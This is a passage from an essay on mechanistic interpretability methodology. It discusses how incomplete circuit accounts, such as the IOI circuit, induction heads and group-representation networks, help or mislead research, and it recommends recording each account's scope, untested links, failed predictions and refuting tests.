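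Chughtai and colleagues were right about where the information lies, and right that the choice of representations varies between networks. Their claim that the neurons multiply matrices has held up much less well. The coset account describes individual neurons better, but Stander and colleagues' claim to have "completely" reverse-engineered the networks was premature. Related questions are still open. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) uses representation theory to study how training produces this structure for any finite group. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists the choice of representations as an open problem, and distinguishes the theorem that the representation algorithm works from the empirical claim that trained networks use it.

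### What a partly false account can contribute

In *False Models as Means to Truer Theories* (1987), the philosopher of science William Wimsatt argued that scientists often make progress with models they know to be false. This works best when they can trace a model's failure to a particular part of it. In one of his examples, a simple genetic model assumes that exchanges between paired chromosomes occur independently along their length. Geneticists needed this model as a baseline to measure how real data differed from it, and the differences showed that one exchange makes another nearby less likely.

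The induction-head account was false but useful, because it made separate claims about the query, key and value. Scoring these claims separately showed that the one about the query needed the most work. The IOI account also provided a baseline, since two heads that write against the correct answer are puzzling only once someone has worked out which answer the other heads promote. The representation account was useful because Chughtai and colleagues divided their evidence into separate claims, so Stander and colleagues could accept some and reject others.

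An incomplete account can also be what philosophers of science call a mechanism sketch, a description of a mechanism that still contains gaps or black boxes. Machamer, Darden and Craver introduced the idea in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000). The account of the IOI circuit, for example, gives the order in which the heads act and what most of them pass on, but it treats the MLPs as a black box and doesn't explain how the S-inhibition heads choose where to attend. Researchers can use a sketch like this to decide where to look next, provided its gaps are visible.

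Incomplete accounts also provide tasks, data and methods that later researchers can reuse. Wang and colleagues developed path patching for the IOI study, and many later researchers have used both the method and the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the IOI task partly because existing circuit studies allow comparison. Stander and colleagues could test the representation account directly because they could recreate its experimental setup.

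Wang and colleagues compared their work to the study of model organisms in biology, where detailed study of one species yields findings that apply to others. Self-repair supports the comparison. McDougall and colleagues describe the IOI task as the first known example of self-repair, and other researchers later observed it in larger models. Self-repair affects how researchers interpret nearly every ablation experiment, including those on circuits unrelated to names.

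These benefits depend on the account being precise enough to be proved wrong. The claim that "attention heads work together to find the right name" is consistent with every experiment in this section, so testing it would have been uninformative. The same problem arises if an account's author can explain away any contrary result by adding another backup head.

### When a plausible account does harm

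The philosopher Carl Craver has warned that words such as "inhibit", "encode" and "process" can make a sketch of a mechanism sound complete when it has gaps. "Suppress" can cause this problem in descriptions of the IOI circuit because it refers to two different effects. The S-inhibition heads suppress the name movers' attention to "John", while the negative name movers suppress the logit of a name. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a description of the circuit that OpenAI's language model GPT-5 generated from memory. The description wrongly states that the S-inhibition heads lower the logit of the repeated name, and it credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

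The example also suggests that an incomplete account, though it can be a good starting point for research, is a poor standard for grading automated interpretability systems. If researchers compare a system's findings with the published circuit, the system could score well because it has memorized the paper, or lose marks for finding a real component that the paper left out.

A plausible account can also stop people from looking further. The cases in this section are poor evidence of how often this happens, since we know about their faults only because someone checked. Accounts that nobody has retested may have similar faults. Checking also takes a lot of work. Stander and colleagues report that understanding why their conclusions differed from those of Chughtai and colleagues took extensive effort, although they had a small network, every possible input and well-developed mathematics. Researchers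 who study large language models have none of these advantages.

The usual reply is that publishing an incomplete account lets others correct it sooner. The history of these three cases supports this reply for researchers, but it does little for someone who relies on an account to judge whether a deployed model is safe, because the correction may come too late. Stander and colleagues make a similar distinction. They regard proposed mechanisms as theories until researchers have tested them thoroughly, and they warn that trusting a misleading interpretability technique could be disastrous.

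Other critics object to the effort involved. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that large AI systems are too complex to explain from the bottom up, and that researchers should begin with higher-level patterns in a model's representations. Google DeepMind researchers reported in 2025 that simple linear classifiers were better at detecting harmful requests from a model's activations than classifiers built on sparse-autoencoder features. That experiment tested learned features, not circuits, so it bears only indirectly on the accounts discussed here.

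Some of the criticism comes from people who helped to produce these accounts. Nanda co-authored both the representation account and *Copy Suppression*. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and his colleagues at Google DeepMind explained that their team had turned away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. They now favour problems with a measurable goal, and recommend trying simple methods first. The personal notes in *Causal Scrubbing, 2022* report second-hand that Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the IOI study, linked the causal scrubbing results to Redwood Research's decision to drop some of its interpretability work.

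Defenders of circuit research can reply that simple methods serve a different purpose. A linear classifier can show that a model's activations contain information about harmful requests, but not how the model uses this information or which components would have to change. This reply is strongest when someone needs to know the mechanism. It is weaker when the goal is only to detect or predict a behaviour, because a circuit account then has to outperform a simpler method. The IOI study's prompts that repeat the correct name were a step towards this, but finding them didn't require the circuit.

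The objection about the resources required therefore seems right for many practical tasks, but incomplete accounts have still been useful, mostly for improving methods and revealing effects such as self-repair, which a classifier would not have found. These accounts mainly help other researchers, and only if those researchers can see what an account leaves out.

### What to record so that an account stays useful

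An author can't know in advance which part of an account will fail, but can make each part easy to check. Four things are especially useful to record, and the IOI study supplies an example of each:

| What to record | Example from the IOI circuit |
|---|---|
| Scope: the model, inputs and types of component studied | GPT-2 small; 15 sentence templates with single-token names; attention heads only |
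| Untested links: steps inferred from attention patterns, weights or analogy | whether the weights of the duplicate-token heads really detect matching tokens |
| Failed predictions: tests that the account did not pass | the search for damaging ablations that showed the circuit to be incomplete |
| Refuting result: an outcome that would show a claim to be false | changing where "John" first occurred does not alter the signal from the S-inhibition heads |

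A statement of scope should include which prompts the researcher excluded and why. The induction-head scores, for example, apply only to tokens after which induction is often useful, and the researchers expected lower scores across all tokens. An exact list of components also matters, because accounts change between versions. Wang and colleagues report 28 heads in the conference abstract but 26 in the paper. Anyone comparing a new trace with "the IOI circuit" needs to know which list that name refers to.

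Untested links should appear next to tested ones in the same diagram or table. If the same arrow stands for a path-patching result in one place and a guess in another, people will give both the same weight. Failed predictions should be included too. Gao and Gao's failed formula for how readers divide their attention is useful to the next researcher because they recorded the limit they had set and the error they found.

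Deciding which result would refute an account takes the most thought, because that result has to distinguish the account from its closest rival. For the permutation networks, another match between logits and traces would not have refuted either account. Reversing the sign of one input, or replacing ReLU with the absolute value, was a test that the cancellation mechanism could have failed.

The same approach works for a circuit traced from a neuron. Suppose the neuron is thought to affect the output by changing a later head's query. Ablating the neuron will probably damage the behaviour whether or not this is true. A better test is to ablate the neuron and restore only that head's original query. If the account is right, most of the lost behaviour should return. If little of it returns, the neuron may still matter, but the account has the wrong path or leaves out another that the behaviour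 also needs.
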